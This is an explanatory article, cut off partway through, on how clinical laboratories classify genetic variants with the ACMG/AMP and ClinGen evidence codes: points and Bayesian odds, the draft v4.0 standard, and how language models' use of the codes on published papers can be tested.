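# ClinGen evidence codes for classifying genetic variants, and how well language models apply them to published papers

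## What a variant classification is and who makes it

Variant classification means deciding whether a particular change in a person's DNA causes an inherited disease. Clinical laboratories do it whenever a genetic test finds a change that might matter. In many countries they follow the standards that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued in 2015 together with another US professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Under this ACMG/AMP framework, a trained curator gathers what others have learned about the change and assigns evidence codes, which are short labels such as PS3 or PM3. Each code stands for one kind of evidence and has a strength. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), adapts the codes to particular genes and publishes its own classifications. Much of the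 evidence is in journal articles, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can read the articles and assign the codes.

### A test result and its five possible labels

The laboratory report of a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, might contain the line "MYH7 c.2167C>T (p.Arg723Cys)". MYH7 is a gene, a stretch of DNA with the instructions for one protein, here a motor protein of the heart muscle. A variant is any place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence that laboratories share. "c.2167C>T" means that at position 2,167 of the gene's coding sequence the patient has a T where the reference has a C. "p.Arg723Cys" means that the protein's 723rd amino acid (building block) is cysteine instead of arginine. Geneticists call a swap of one amino acid for another a missense variant. Everyone carries many variants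 and most do no harm, so the line is of little use to a cardiologist until the laboratory adds a judgement, in this case "pathogenic, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, autosomal dominant".

The last two words describe inheritance. Autosomal means that the gene lies outside the sex chromosomes. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. One altered copy is enough to cause a dominant disease, while a recessive disease, such as cystic fibrosis, requires a damaging variant in both copies. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is often a Mendelian disease, meaning that variants in a single gene can cause it. In the framework's founding text, *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) ask laboratories to name the disease and the inheritance pattern whenever they call a variant pathogenic. Their rules cover only Mendelian disease,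 not tumour mutations, drug response or common illnesses such as type 2 diabetes, where many genes each add a little risk. Their classification has five categories.

| Classification | What it means | What a clinician can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | The variant causes the named disease | Use it in decisions about care, with other clinical findings where possible |
| Likely pathogenic | More than 90% certain that it causes the disease | Use it together with other evidence of the disease, such as imaging or an enzyme test, and keep looking for more |
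| Uncertain significance (VUS) | The evidence is too thin, or it conflicts | Make no clinical decision on it; try to resolve it, and perhaps monitor the patient meanwhile |
| Likely benign | More than 90% certain that it is harmless | Rule it out as the cause, together with other information |
| Benign | The variant does not cause the disease | Rule it out as the cause |

Richards and colleagues called the 90% threshold arbitrary. An international cancer guideline had used 95%, but their workgroup judged that clinicians and patients would tolerate slightly more error. They also acknowledged that most variants lacked the data to support any number. Uncertain significance is the default category, so a VUS may be a variant that nobody has studied or one with good evidence both for and against its causing disease. A July 2026 ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, *Points to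 consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, added guidance on how laboratories should report and explain such results.

A wrong classification can harm a patient's relatives as well as the patient. After a pathogenic result, clinics offer relatives a test for the same variant. In families with heart disease, relatives who lack the variant may stop having heart scans. If the variant is actually harmless and something else caused the disease, some of those relatives are still at risk but no longer get check-ups. The UK's Association for Clinical Genomic Science, which adopted the framework in 2016, warns of this harm in its guidelines for diagnostic laboratories (ACGS, 2024).

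### The variant and the patient

The word "pathogenic" describes a variant, and whether that variant explains a given patient's illness is a separate judgement. In a 2026 talk, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, Laner distinguishes the probability that a variant causes a disease from the probability that a patient's diagnosis is correct, and applies the ACMG/AMP rules only to the former. For example, the variant p.Phe508del, a three-letter deletion in the gene CFTR, is pathogenic for cystic fibrosis, whoever has it. But a person with a chronic cough and only one copy of the variant is a carrier, and the cough most likely has another cause.

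Richards and colleagues tell laboratories not to call the same variant pathogenic in one patient and harmless in another. Instead, the laboratory pools every known case and reaches one conclusion about the variant. The clinical team then makes the diagnosis. The data-sharing platform described in *DECIPHER* has a separate form for this step, where the team considers factors such as the age at which symptoms began and records an outcome such as "uncertain genetic diagnosis".

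Classifying a variant also assumes that its gene causes the disease. *The Gene Curation Coalition*, written by the founders of an international group of gene databases, calls this a prerequisite. Richards and colleagues recommend that laboratories label every variant uncertain if its gene has not been proven to cause the disease, however damaging the variant looks.

### Where the evidence comes from

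ClinGen's experts summarized the case for p.Arg723Cys, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reprinted their summary as an example in its *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data*. The summary labels evidence with codes from a set of 28. The first letter of a code gives the direction, P for pathogenic or B for benign. The next letter or two give the usual strength: VS for very strong, S for strong, M for moderate, P for supporting, and A for stand-alone, which is used only in the benign code BA1. The number distinguishes codes with the same letters. A curator who moves a code up or down from its usual strength adds a suffix, as in PP1_Strong.

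The experts found more than 20 people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy who carried the variant (PS4). In one of them it was de novo, meaning that neither parent had it (PM6). Within families, seven affected people had inherited the variant along with the disease (PP1_Strong). In ExAC, a database of variants in the general population, it was on 2 of 66,738 European chromosomes (PM2). It lies in a region of the protein where missense variants are more likely to be associated with disease (PM1), a different pathogenic variant affects the same amino acid (PM5), and software predicts that it is damaging (PP3). The only evidence that the variant is benign was at the supporting level (BP2): five of the probands, the patients through whom the families came to be studied, carried a second variant in a related gene. The experts kept BP2 on the list but decided that it did not conflict with their conclusion,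 because some patients have a second variant, which may make their disease worse.

The patient count alone draws on six papers and two unpublished laboratory records. Five of the six papers also supply evidence for another code, and two of them support a pathogenic classification under PS4 and a benign one under BP2. A curator therefore has to check each paper against more than one code.

ClinGen's curation software automatically fetches population frequencies, computer predictions and facts about the gene. Curators find evidence from experiments and patients in the literature or in laboratory records and enter it by hand, according to the FDA's description of the process.

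Finding this evidence in published papers is slow. Authors name the same variant in different ways, which Shah, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants*, call a key obstacle for software too. Research groups publish the same family more than once, and a curator who misses the overlap counts the same patients twice. Richards and colleagues suggest looking first for shared authors or institutions. An experiment on a protein may not reflect what the protein does in the body, and many papers assert a classification without supporting it. Laner tells curators never to accept a label uncritically, whether it comes from a table of variants "known as pathogenic", a database or an AI tool, and to check the underlying evidence. He also advises starting from the assumption that the variant is harmless and trying to disprove it, because people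 who set out to find a cause of disease tend to overlook evidence that does not fit.

### ClinGen, its expert panels and their public record

ClinGen began in 2013 and produces no sequencing data of its own. Riggs (2026), in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*, reported 2,820 members from 76 countries in April 2026 and current funding through that year. Some of its groups judge whether a gene causes a disease. Others, the variant curation expert panels (VCEPs), adapt the 2015 codes to a gene or a group of related diseases and classify variants. Riggs listed 76 of these panels, 40 of them with full approval.

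To be approved, a new panel must draft a specification (the published rules for applying each code to its genes), test the rules on variants whose status is already known, and submit them to a ClinGen committee. Its members must come from at least three institutions and together have clinical, laboratory and research expertise. The pulmonary hypertension panel, which describes its work in *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants*, had 16 members from nine institutions in six countries when ClinGen approved it in February 2024.

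Expert panel specifications can help settle disagreements between laboratories. *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results*, a study from the NIH's All of Us research programme, reports that laboratories resolved their differences over 54 variants where the disagreement affected what they would report. Expert panel rules played a part in 18 of those, at a time when panels had covered only five of the genes on ACMG's list for reporting incidental findings.

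Within an approved panel, at least two people review each variant. A biocurator, who need not be an expert on the disease, assembles the evidence in a web application called the Variant Curation Interface and writes a reason for applying or rejecting each code. According to ClinGen's *About Variant Curation*, any interested curator can use the application. The software combines the codes into a tentative classification, which the biocurator may accept or change. Two experts then assess the file blind, or the full panel does if two biocurators have already worked on it separately. The panel gives final approval by consensus or majority vote. If a vote fails, members either leave the variant unclassified or choose the more cautious label. They can also overrule the calculated result if they explain why. They review likely pathogenic and uncertain variants again every two years.

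Approved classifications go to two public databases. ClinGen's own Evidence Repository lists each variant with its codes, the reasons for them and the references. Shah and colleagues reported that in June 2025 it held 10,527 variants in more than 140 genes, classified by 37 panels. ClinVar, run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, is much broader. Its staff accept nearly all submissions from laboratories and researchers and do not classify variants themselves, so one variant can have several conflicting entries. ClinGen's *Guidelines for Applying for Review Status in ClinVar* (2015) explain ClinVar's rating system, which gives each entry up to four stars according to how much review it has had and ranks an expert panel's entry above a single laboratory's.

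In December 2018 the FDA recognised ClinGen's expert classifications as valid scientific evidence, so a company seeking approval for a genetic test can rely on them. The agency examined ClinGen's procedures and the work of three panels, which covered inherited cardiomyopathy, the developmental disorders called RASopathies, and the gene behind phenylketonuria. It did not check every variant, and it limited recognition to inherited variants that are highly likely to cause disease in people who carry them. ClinGen warns on the repository's front page that the information is not intended for direct diagnostic use.

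The repository is an obvious answer key for testing software because it gives the codes as well as the final label. However, panels concentrate on difficult variants and on those where ClinVar's submitters disagree, so its contents are not a random sample of what a laboratory sees. Companies that build language models can also access it. Shah and colleagues report that about 2.4% of requests to ClinGen's data services come from AI web crawlers, and a model trained on a panel's summary may recall the answer instead of working it out from the paper.

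### What applying a code involves

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Given an article and a question, it writes an answer. It relies on what it learned in training and on any rules the user supplies with the question, whereas older rule-based software follows steps that a programmer wrote.

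A tester can split the question of whether the model applied the code correctly into several questions and score each one separately. For example, the model might have an article about a family with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and the cardiomyopathy panel's rules for MYH7.

1. Is the variant in the paper? The authors may have called p.Arg723Cys by an older name, or they may describe p.Arg723Gly, a different change at the same place.
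2. Which code fits the evidence? A family tree bears on PP1, the code for a variant that travels with the disease. The same article may add a patient to the count for PS4.
3. Is the code met? The panel applies PP1 only from three meioses upwards, a meiosis being one passing-on of the gene from parent to child. A family with two gets no code.
4. In which direction does the evidence point? If affected relatives lack the variant, the family counts towards benign, under BS4.
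5. At what strength? Three meioses are supporting evidence, five are moderate and seven are strong.

Tests of language models usually pair one variant with one paper, while panels consider all the evidence on a variant together. For example, the seven affected people counted toward PP1_Strong for p.Arg723Cys came from one paper and two laboratory records. A model that reads only the paper and answers "supporting" could therefore be right about the paper and still differ from the repository.

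## How codes and strengths add up to a classification

The experts classified p.Arg723Cys using eight codes. A fixed procedure turns a list of codes and their strengths into a classification, so the curator's judgement lies in choosing the codes and deciding how much each one counts.

### What a code name contains

PS3 is pathogenic evidence that is strong by default, and the 3 does not rank it against PS1, PS2 or PS4. P means pathogenic as the first letter of a code and supporting as the second, so PP3 is supporting evidence that a variant is pathogenic, and BP4 is supporting evidence that it is benign.

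A code's strength changes when the evidence is better or worse than usual. Under the rules of Richards and colleagues, PM3 goes from moderate to strong if several patients carry the variant in trans with other pathogenic variants, meaning on the other copy of the gene. PS4 drops to moderate when a variant is too rare for a proper comparison of patients with controls but has been found in several unrelated patients and in no controls.

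A suffix, as in PS3_Moderate, records a change in a code's strength and overrides the default indicated by its letters. PS3_Supporting therefore counts as much as PP3 with no suffix, even though the S in PS3 stands for "strong". A code without a suffix keeps its default strength, so writing "PS3" alone records strong evidence, whether or not the writer intends it.

One kind of experiment can lead to several of these labels. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* reports measurements of the electrical activity of variants in SCN5A, which can cause the heart-rhythm disorder Brugada syndrome. Depending on how much function a variant had lost, it received PS3 at the strong, moderate or supporting level, or BS3 at the moderate or supporting level. The 2015 framework had no moderate level for benign evidence.

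### The 28 criteria

The table groups the codes by kind of evidence. It includes codes that involve splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene before making protein from it, and truncating variants, which cut the protein short.

| Kind of evidence | Codes for pathogenic | Codes for benign |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in patients and the population | PS4: much commoner in patients than in controls. PM2: absent from population databases, or extremely rare if the disease is recessive | BA1: frequency above 5%. BS1: commoner than the disease allows. BS2: present in a healthy adult although the disease should have appeared early |
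| Predicted effect of the change | PVS1: should abolish the gene's product, where such loss causes the disease. PS1: same amino acid change as a known pathogenic variant. PM4: alters the protein's length. PM5: a different change at the same amino acid is pathogenic. PP3: software predicts damage | BP1: missense variant in a gene where mainly truncating variants cause disease. BP3: small in-frame insertion or deletion in a repetitive region. BP4: software predicts no effect. BP7: leaves the amino acid unchanged, with no predicted effect on splicing |
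| Experiments and knowledge of the protein | PS3: a well-established laboratory test shows damage. PM1: lies in a hot spot or critical region without benign variants. PP2: missense variant in a gene with few benign ones | BS3: a well-established laboratory test shows no damage |
| Inheritance within families | PP1: travels with the disease. PS2: new in the patient, parents confirmed. PM6: new in the patient, parents assumed | BS4: affected relatives lack it |
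| A second variant in the same gene | PM3: in trans with a pathogenic variant, recessive disease | BP2: in trans with a pathogenic variant in a fully penetrant dominant disease, or on the same copy as one in any disease |
| The patient's illness | PP4: signs highly specific to a disease with a single genetic cause | BP5: another genetic cause explains the illness |
| Someone else's verdict | PP5: a reputable source calls it pathogenic | BP6: a reputable source calls it benign |

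ClinGen has withdrawn the two codes in the last row, for reasons explained below. "Fully penetrant" in the BP2 entry means everyone with the variant gets the disease.

### The 2015 combining rules

The ACMG/AMP workgroup's draft, presented at a professional meeting in November 2013, offered two ways to combine codes. One was a list of combinations, and the other gave each code positive or negative points and classified the variant by the total. Most respondents preferred points, but the workgroup chose the list because using numbers would have implied a quantitative understanding of the evidence that nobody yet had. The published list has eight combinations for pathogenic, six for likely pathogenic and two each for likely benign and benign.

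| Classification | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 1 very strong, plus at least 1 strong, or at least 2 moderate, or 1 moderate and 1 supporting, or at least 2 supporting |
| | At least 2 strong |
| | 1 strong, plus at least 3 moderate, or 2 moderate and at least 2 supporting, or 1 moderate and at least 4 supporting |
| Likely pathogenic | 1 very strong and 1 moderate |
| | 1 strong, plus 1 or 2 moderate, or at least 2 supporting |
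| | At least 3 moderate; or 2 moderate and at least 2 supporting; or 1 moderate and at least 4 supporting |
| Likely benign | 1 strong and 1 supporting; or at least 2 supporting |
| Benign | BA1 alone; or at least 2 strong |
| Uncertain significance | Anything else, and any case where pathogenic and benign criteria contradict each other |

The last row is the hardest to apply because Richards and colleagues did not define how strong the evidence on each side must be to count as a contradiction. Read literally, the rule would have made p.Arg723Cys a VUS, because it had one supporting benign code, BP2, against seven pathogenic ones. The experts used their judgement and classified it as pathogenic. A curator can settle such cases by judgement and a panel can vote, but software needs an explicit rule.

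### The odds underneath the rules

In 2018 Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues examined, in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, whether the list followed a consistent probability calculation. They found that it came very close, although two workgroup members told them the workgroup had not had such a calculation in mind.

Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. Each piece of evidence then has an OddsPath, the odds of pathogenicity that it gives: how many times more likely that evidence would be if the variant were pathogenic than if it were benign. The result is the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

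posterior = (odds × prior) / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

If the pieces of evidence are independent, their odds multiply. Two supporting codes have the odds of one supporting code squared.

To put the strengths on a scale, Tavtigian and colleagues assumed that the odds for each strength equal the odds for the next weaker one raised to some power, and searched for the power that best fitted the 2015 list. With a power of 2, many combinations in the same class had identical odds, and no other value they tried came close. This happens because, in the list, two codes of one strength can often replace one code of the next strength up. For example, one strong and one moderate code make a variant likely pathogenic, and so do one strong and two supporting codes. A moderate code is therefore worth two supporting codes, a strong code four and a very strong code eight.

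The odds can be derived from the six combinations of codes that make a variant likely pathogenic. If one supporting code counts as one unit, the minimum for five of the six combinations is exactly six units. Likely pathogenic means at least 90% certain, and raising a prior of 0.10 to a posterior of 0.90 takes odds of 81. Six equal factors that multiply to 81 are 2.08 each, so one unit has odds of 2.08 and eight units have odds of 350.

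| Strength | Odds for pathogenic | Odds for benign |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 350 | not in the 2015 list |
| Strong | 18.7 (square root of 350) | 0.053 |
| Moderate | 4.33 (square root of 18.7) | not in the 2015 list |
| Supporting | 2.08 (square root of 4.33) | 0.48 |

The odds for benign evidence are the reciprocals of the odds for pathogenic evidence of the same strength. BA1 has no entry because it classifies a variant as benign regardless of other evidence, which Bayesian reasoning does not allow.

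Tavtigian and colleagues chose a prior of 0.10, reasoning that a test of a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants worth looking at, of which perhaps one causes the disease. Measurements for some groups of variants in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 had also given roughly that figure. The 2015 framework implies a prior of at least 10%, since a variant with no codes is a VUS and the VUS range starts at 10%.

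Two of the eighteen combinations on the 2015 list did not match their posterior probabilities. One very strong code plus one moderate code has a posterior of 0.994, above Tavtigian and colleagues' 0.99 threshold for pathogenic, but the list classifies the combination as only likely pathogenic. Two strong codes have a posterior of 0.975, which is below the threshold, but the list classifies them as pathogenic. The second mismatch worried the group more because it overstates the evidence that a variant is pathogenic. They suggested that laboratories require another moderate code or two more supporting codes before calling such a variant pathogenic.

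The calculation also handles mixed evidence. Two strong pathogenic codes and one supporting benign code give a probability of pathogenicity of 0.949, which is still likely pathogenic, so one weak piece of benign evidence no longer cancels strong pathogenic evidence. If the benign code is strong instead, the probability is 0.675 and the variant is a VUS.

### From odds to points

Adding points is easier than multiplying odds, and curators can do it because the odds for each strength of evidence are a power of 2.08. The follow-up paper, *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 points to supporting, moderate, strong and very strong evidence, with a minus sign for benign evidence. Each extra point multiplies the odds by 2.08.

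Researchers used the cut-offs below in *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, and many other groups use the same set. The probabilities come from the formula above with a prior of 0.10.

| Total points | Classification | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | 0.994 and above |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 0.90 to 0.988 |
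| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 0.10 to 0.81 |
| −6 to −1 | Likely benign | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| −7 or less | Benign | below 0.001 |

For p.Arg723Cys, PS4 and PP1_Strong add 4 points each; PM1, PM2, PM5 and PM6 add 2 each; and PP3 adds 1. BP2 subtracts 1, which lowers the total from 17 to 16, still well within the pathogenic range.

Mostly the points and the 2015 list agree. Where they part, it is usually because the list has a gap.

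| Codes | 2015 list | Points | Probability | Class by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very strong, 1 moderate | Likely pathogenic | 10 | 0.994 | Pathogenic |
| 2 strong | Pathogenic | 8 | 0.975 | Likely pathogenic |
| 1 very strong, nothing else | Uncertain | 8 | 0.975 | Likely pathogenic |
| 6 supporting | Uncertain | 6 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| 1 supporting benign | Uncertain | −1 | 0.05 | Likely benign |
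| 1 strong benign | Uncertain | −4 | 0.006 | Likely benign |

*Assessing Allele Frequency Information* used points to recalculate 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, and the class changed for 299 of them (4.5%). Sixty-one moved from uncertain to likely benign, as expected if a single benign code is now enough. Another 43 fell from pathogenic to uncertain. The new arithmetic alone cannot explain these, because the weakest pathogenic combination on the 2015 list is still worth 8 points, which is above the uncertain range. They must also reflect benign codes that now subtract points, panels with their own combining rules, or experts who overruled the calculation.

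Some researchers don't accept that one supporting benign code is enough to make a variant likely benign. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* used the same points but started likely benign at −2, so a variant with −1 stayed uncertain. That is closer to the 2015 list, which requires two supporting codes. Anyone comparing two sets of classifications has to check the cut-offs first.

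A weakness of the point system is that every cut-off assumes a prior of 0.10, but the points don't show it. Suppose a laboratory finds a variant by chance in a person without symptoms, where a fair prior is 0.01. Six points still mean odds of 81, but the posterior is now 0.45 instead of 0.90. The variant would still be labelled "likely pathogenic". Richards and colleagues had already asked for extra caution with variants unrelated to the reason for testing, because few of them are pathogenic.

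The scale also gives all codes of the same strength equal weight. Tavtigian and colleagues called this a reasonable simplification that might be wrong, and noted that evidence such as the number of affected relatives varies continuously, while the strength categories change in steps.

### What one wrong strength does

Suppose a missense variant has three pieces of evidence. It is missing from the population databases, which many laboratories now count only as PM2_Supporting. Prediction software rates it as damaging at the lowest level that counts, which earns PP3_Supporting. Finally, a paper reports that cells carrying the variant make an enzyme with reduced activity. The experiment is sound but small, with few control variants of known effect. *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019) sets out the ClinGen method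 for setting the strength of PS3 from an assay's validation, and under that method the experiment earns PS3_Supporting.

That makes 3 points. The odds are 2.08 × 2.08 × 2.08, or about 9, and the posterior probability that the variant is pathogenic is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.50, which makes it a VUS.

Now let the curator, or a model, read the same paper and record PS3 at its default strength.

| How the experiment is coded | Total points | Odds | Probability | Classification |
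|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS3_Supporting (wrong direction) | 1 | 2.08 | 0.19 | Uncertain |
| No code | 2 | 4.33 | 0.32 | Uncertain |
| PS3_Supporting (correct) | 3 | 9 | 0.50 | Uncertain |
| PS3_Moderate | 4 | 18.7 | 0.68 | Uncertain |
| PS3 (strong by default) | 6 | 81 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |

The paper, the code and the direction are all correct. Only the strength is wrong, but that error moves the variant from uncertain significance, which should not guide decisions about care, to likely pathogenic, which can. The 2015 list gives the same result, since it also classifies a variant with one strong code and two supporting ones as likely pathogenic. Relatives may now be offered a test for a variant that has an even chance of being harmless.

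The cruder mistakes in the table do less damage. Missing the paper altogether leaves the variant uncertain, and so does getting the direction backwards at supporting strength. The effect of a mistake depends on the variant's true total. Three surplus points change nothing if that total is 0, 1 or 2, or if it is already 10 or more. They change the class if the total is 3 to 5 or 7 to 9, and they move a variant at −1, −2 or −3 from likely benign to uncertain. Variants under active study are often just short of a cut-off, because one more paper could settle their classification.

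So a test that checks only whether a language model picked PS3 would score the answer in the bottom row as fully correct. Scoring strength separately is the only way to detect the error in strength.

### Why a paper's "pathogenic" is not evidence

Papers often classify the variants they report, and the 2015 guidelines let curators count some of those classifications as evidence. The codes PP5 and BP6 gave supporting weight to a recent classification from a reputable source, such as a laboratory with long experience of the disease, if the evidence behind it was unavailable. If the evidence was available, Richards and colleagues wanted curators to ignore the classification and code the evidence itself.

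In *The ACMG/AMP reputable source criteria for the interpretation of sequence variants*, a 2018 letter on behalf of a ClinGen working group, Biesecker and Harrison told laboratories to stop using both reputable source codes, PP5 and BP6. A source reaches its classification by the same calculation the curator is about to do, most likely using the same population database, similar software and perhaps the same papers. Adding a point for the source's opinion therefore counts that evidence twice. If the source was wrong, the error spreads to the next laboratory as coded evidence, and a third laboratory can then cite two reputable sources for it.

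PP5 and BP6 have been slow to fall out of use. Teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) list the letter as the end of the reputable source criteria, but Laner was still marking PP5 as "not valid" in examples of faulty classifications in April 2026. Seven years after the letter, Illumina's *New in Emedgene V100.39.0* (2025), the release notes for a program that laboratories use to analyse variants, announced that users could choose to leave PP5 and BP6 out of the automatic calculation.

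Some codes depend on the classification of a different variant. PS1 and PM5 need a known pathogenic variant at the same amino acid, and PM3 needs one on the other copy of the gene. For these codes, the curator should check how the other variant was classified. Laner makes an exception to the rule against relying on others' classifications for those from expert panels, whose codes and reasons are open to inspection.

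Language models can have trouble separating a paper's conclusion from its evidence, because the conclusion is usually the clearest sentence in the paper. A model that answers "PS3, strong" after reading that the authors proved the variant pathogenic may be repeating their confidence instead of assessing the evidence in the methods and results.

### Counting one finding twice

Multiplying odds is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. When two codes describe the same fact, the total is too high even though each code looks correct by itself.

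In the standard example, a variant changes one of the two bases next to an exon, a stretch of a gene that ends up in the finished RNA. Such a change usually disrupts splicing, so the curator applies PVS1 on the assumption that the gene's product is lost. A paper then shows, in RNA from the patient's blood, that the cell does skip the exon. Adding PS3 for this experiment would count the same loss twice, because PVS1 already assumed it. With both codes the variant would have 12 points and be pathogenic, while with PVS1 alone it has 8 points and is likely pathogenic. Under the 2015 list, PVS1 alone leaves it a VUS, because one very strong code by itself matches no combination.

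ClinGen recommends recording the RNA result under PVS1, with a note that RNA data support it, and keeping PS3 for experiments that measure something splicing tests do not capture (Walker, de la Hoya and colleagues, 2023, *Using the ACMG/AMP framework to capture evidence*). Laner abbreviates the resulting code to PVS1_RNA.

Prediction software can lead to the same mistake. Two programs that both rate a variant as damaging may not provide independent evidence, because many programs draw on the same data, such as how little an amino acid has changed over evolution. Richards and colleagues therefore allow PP3 only once per variant. Different codes can also overlap. A program may rate a variant as damaging partly because it lies in a critical region, and PM1 is based entirely on that location. The researchers in the SCN5A study tested limiting PP3 and PM1 together to the weight of one strong code,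 following an earlier ClinGen calibration of prediction software.

The same patient can support two codes if each code relies on a different fact. For p.Arg723Cys, one of the people counted under PS4 was also the source of PM6. The person counted toward PS4 because they were ill, and toward PM6 because neither parent had the variant. A curator or program has to check what each code adds to the others, and a test that scores one code at a time does not measure this.

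### The draft successor, SVC v4.0

ACMG, AMP, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) and ClinGen are writing SVC (sequence variant classification) v4.0 to replace the 2015 standards. According to ACMG (2025), which presented the draft at its annual meeting, the new version keeps the five categories but replaces the list of combinations with points. The 2013 workgroup had turned down a points system.

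ClinGen's trial software also uses new names for the codes, such as CLN_AFF for affected patients, CLN_DNV for de novo cases, CLN_ALT for another cause of the illness, and POP_FRQ for population frequency. Each name gives only the type of evidence, and a separate number gives its strength, so a letter in the name can't lead readers to mistake a supporting finding for a strong one.

ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft plan for storing the new classifications as data, sorts evidence into three categories: human observation, locus specificity (how closely the findings point to this one gene), and functional and predictive data. Related scores within a category add up until they reach a cap, which limits how much overlapping evidence can count. In the worked example, a variant that causes hearing loss earns 2.5 points from patients with one copy of it and 3 from de novo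 cases, and the cap reduces the total from 5.5 to 5. The example is unfinished. Its three categories score 9, 4 and 7, which add up to 20, but the stated total is 16, and the draft does not explain the difference.

The draft uses flow diagrams to guide the curator to the number of points. Laner compares it with the 2015 text using the example of a nonsense variant, which puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene. The 2015 text advises caution if the stop lies near the gene's end, or if some versions of the RNA leave that part out, but doesn't specify how much this should weaken the evidence. In the draft, each of these questions is a branch in a diagram. That ought to suit software, since a branch with a defined outcome is easier to program and check than professional judgement.

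The draft keeps the pathogenic cut-offs at 6 and 10 but makes it easier to classify a variant as benign. The Bayesian version of the 2015 rules required a probability below 0.1% for benign, and the draft raises that limit to 1%. By the formula above, a total of −4 has a probability of 0.6% and −3 has 1.2%, so benign starts at −4 instead of −7, and likely benign runs from −3 to −1. A total of −4 is only likely benign under the older cut-offs, so a laboratory that gives a language model a table of thresholds has to take it from the same framework as the codes.

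Some curators disliked the lower threshold. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports a test in which laboratories classified 30 variants from supplied evidence and mostly reached the same broad class. When asked whether they agreed with the class the draft standards produced, more than 20% of curators objected for four variants, three of which had become likely benign on a single point. For two variants, 42% objected. A 5% probability of being pathogenic fits the definition of likely benign, but it is hard to tell a family that a variant is probably harmless because of one weak finding.

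Biesecker and colleagues expected the third phase of the pilot, open to anyone, to begin in March 2026. It opened on 14 July, according to ClinGen's *v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), after the tool had been offline for part of June. Over the next ten days ClinGen changed how the calculator handles splicing evidence, added caps and released the CLN_AFF steps for X-linked diseases. The log's latest entry, from 24 July, records neither an end to the phase nor a final standard, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* opens with a warning that the draft is not for clinical use.

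*ACMG V4 Draft Preview*, a blog post from the software consultancy Zifo, had predicted that the new standard would be released by mid-2026 and reported that the working group recommends a one-year transition. Laboratories therefore still classify patients' variants with the 2015 codes, and will for some time after the release.

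## Finding the rules, the papers and the variant

Before adding up the evidence, a curator has to identify the variant, the disease and the version of the rules, and then find the papers. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because codes for the wrong variant look just like codes for the right one.

The variant p.Trp24Ter in the gene GJB2 is a good example. GJB2 encodes connexin 26, a protein that forms channels between neighbouring cells, and changes in the gene are the most common cause of inherited deafness in many populations. The variant puts a stop signal where the protein's 24th amino acid, tryptophan, should be.

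### One disease, one inheritance pattern, one set of rules

In the Variant Curation Interface, curators look up a variant by its ClinVar or ClinGen Allele Registry number, not by name. They can also register new variants in the Allele Registry. According to ClinGen's guide to the software, each record has one disease, one mode of inheritance and one specification.

A variant's classification can depend on the disease. ClinGen's hearing loss panel classified p.Trp24Ter as pathogenic for recessive deafness without other symptoms. MGeND's *Annotation Detail*, a Japanese database's copy of the ClinVar entry, lists a laboratory's classification of the same variant as likely benign for hystrix-like ichthyosis with hearing loss, a rare skin disorder. The two labels do not conflict, since a variant that causes one disease need not cause another. But if someone asks a language model whether p.Trp24Ter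 is pathogenic without naming the disease, either answer could be correct.

Next the curator looks for a specification in ClinGen's Criteria Specification Registry, which holds the panels' published rules. Panels revise these rules, so the curator has to check the version. For ACADVL, a gene in which variants can cause a disorder of fat metabolism, ClinGen released version 2.0.0 in May 2025 and archived version 1. In the same month the registry began to accept specifications that use points, according to ClinGen's *All CSpec Registry API News*, so the curator also has to check whether a panel's rules use them.

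### How a panel rewrites a code

The hearing loss panel explained its rules in *Expert Specification of the ACMG/AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines for Genetic Hearing Loss* (Oza, DiStefano and colleagues, 2018). The panel left three of the 28 codes unchanged, dropped four and rewrote 21. The table compares some of the 2015 wording with the revised rules in ClinGen's registry, as they apply to recessive deafness and GJB2.

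| Code | 2015 framework | Hearing loss panel |
|---|---|---|
| BA1 | Frequency above 5% | Frequency of 0.5% or more |
| PM2 | Absent or extremely rare: moderate | 0.007% or less: supporting |
| PM3 | In trans with a pathogenic variant: moderate | One patient: moderate. Two: strong. Four: very strong |
| PS3 | Well-established test shows damage: strong | Mouse bred with the variant shows the disease: strong. Electrical or dye test of the channels: moderate |
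| PP3 | Several programs predict damage | Score of at least 0.7 from the program REVEL, or a predicted effect on splicing |

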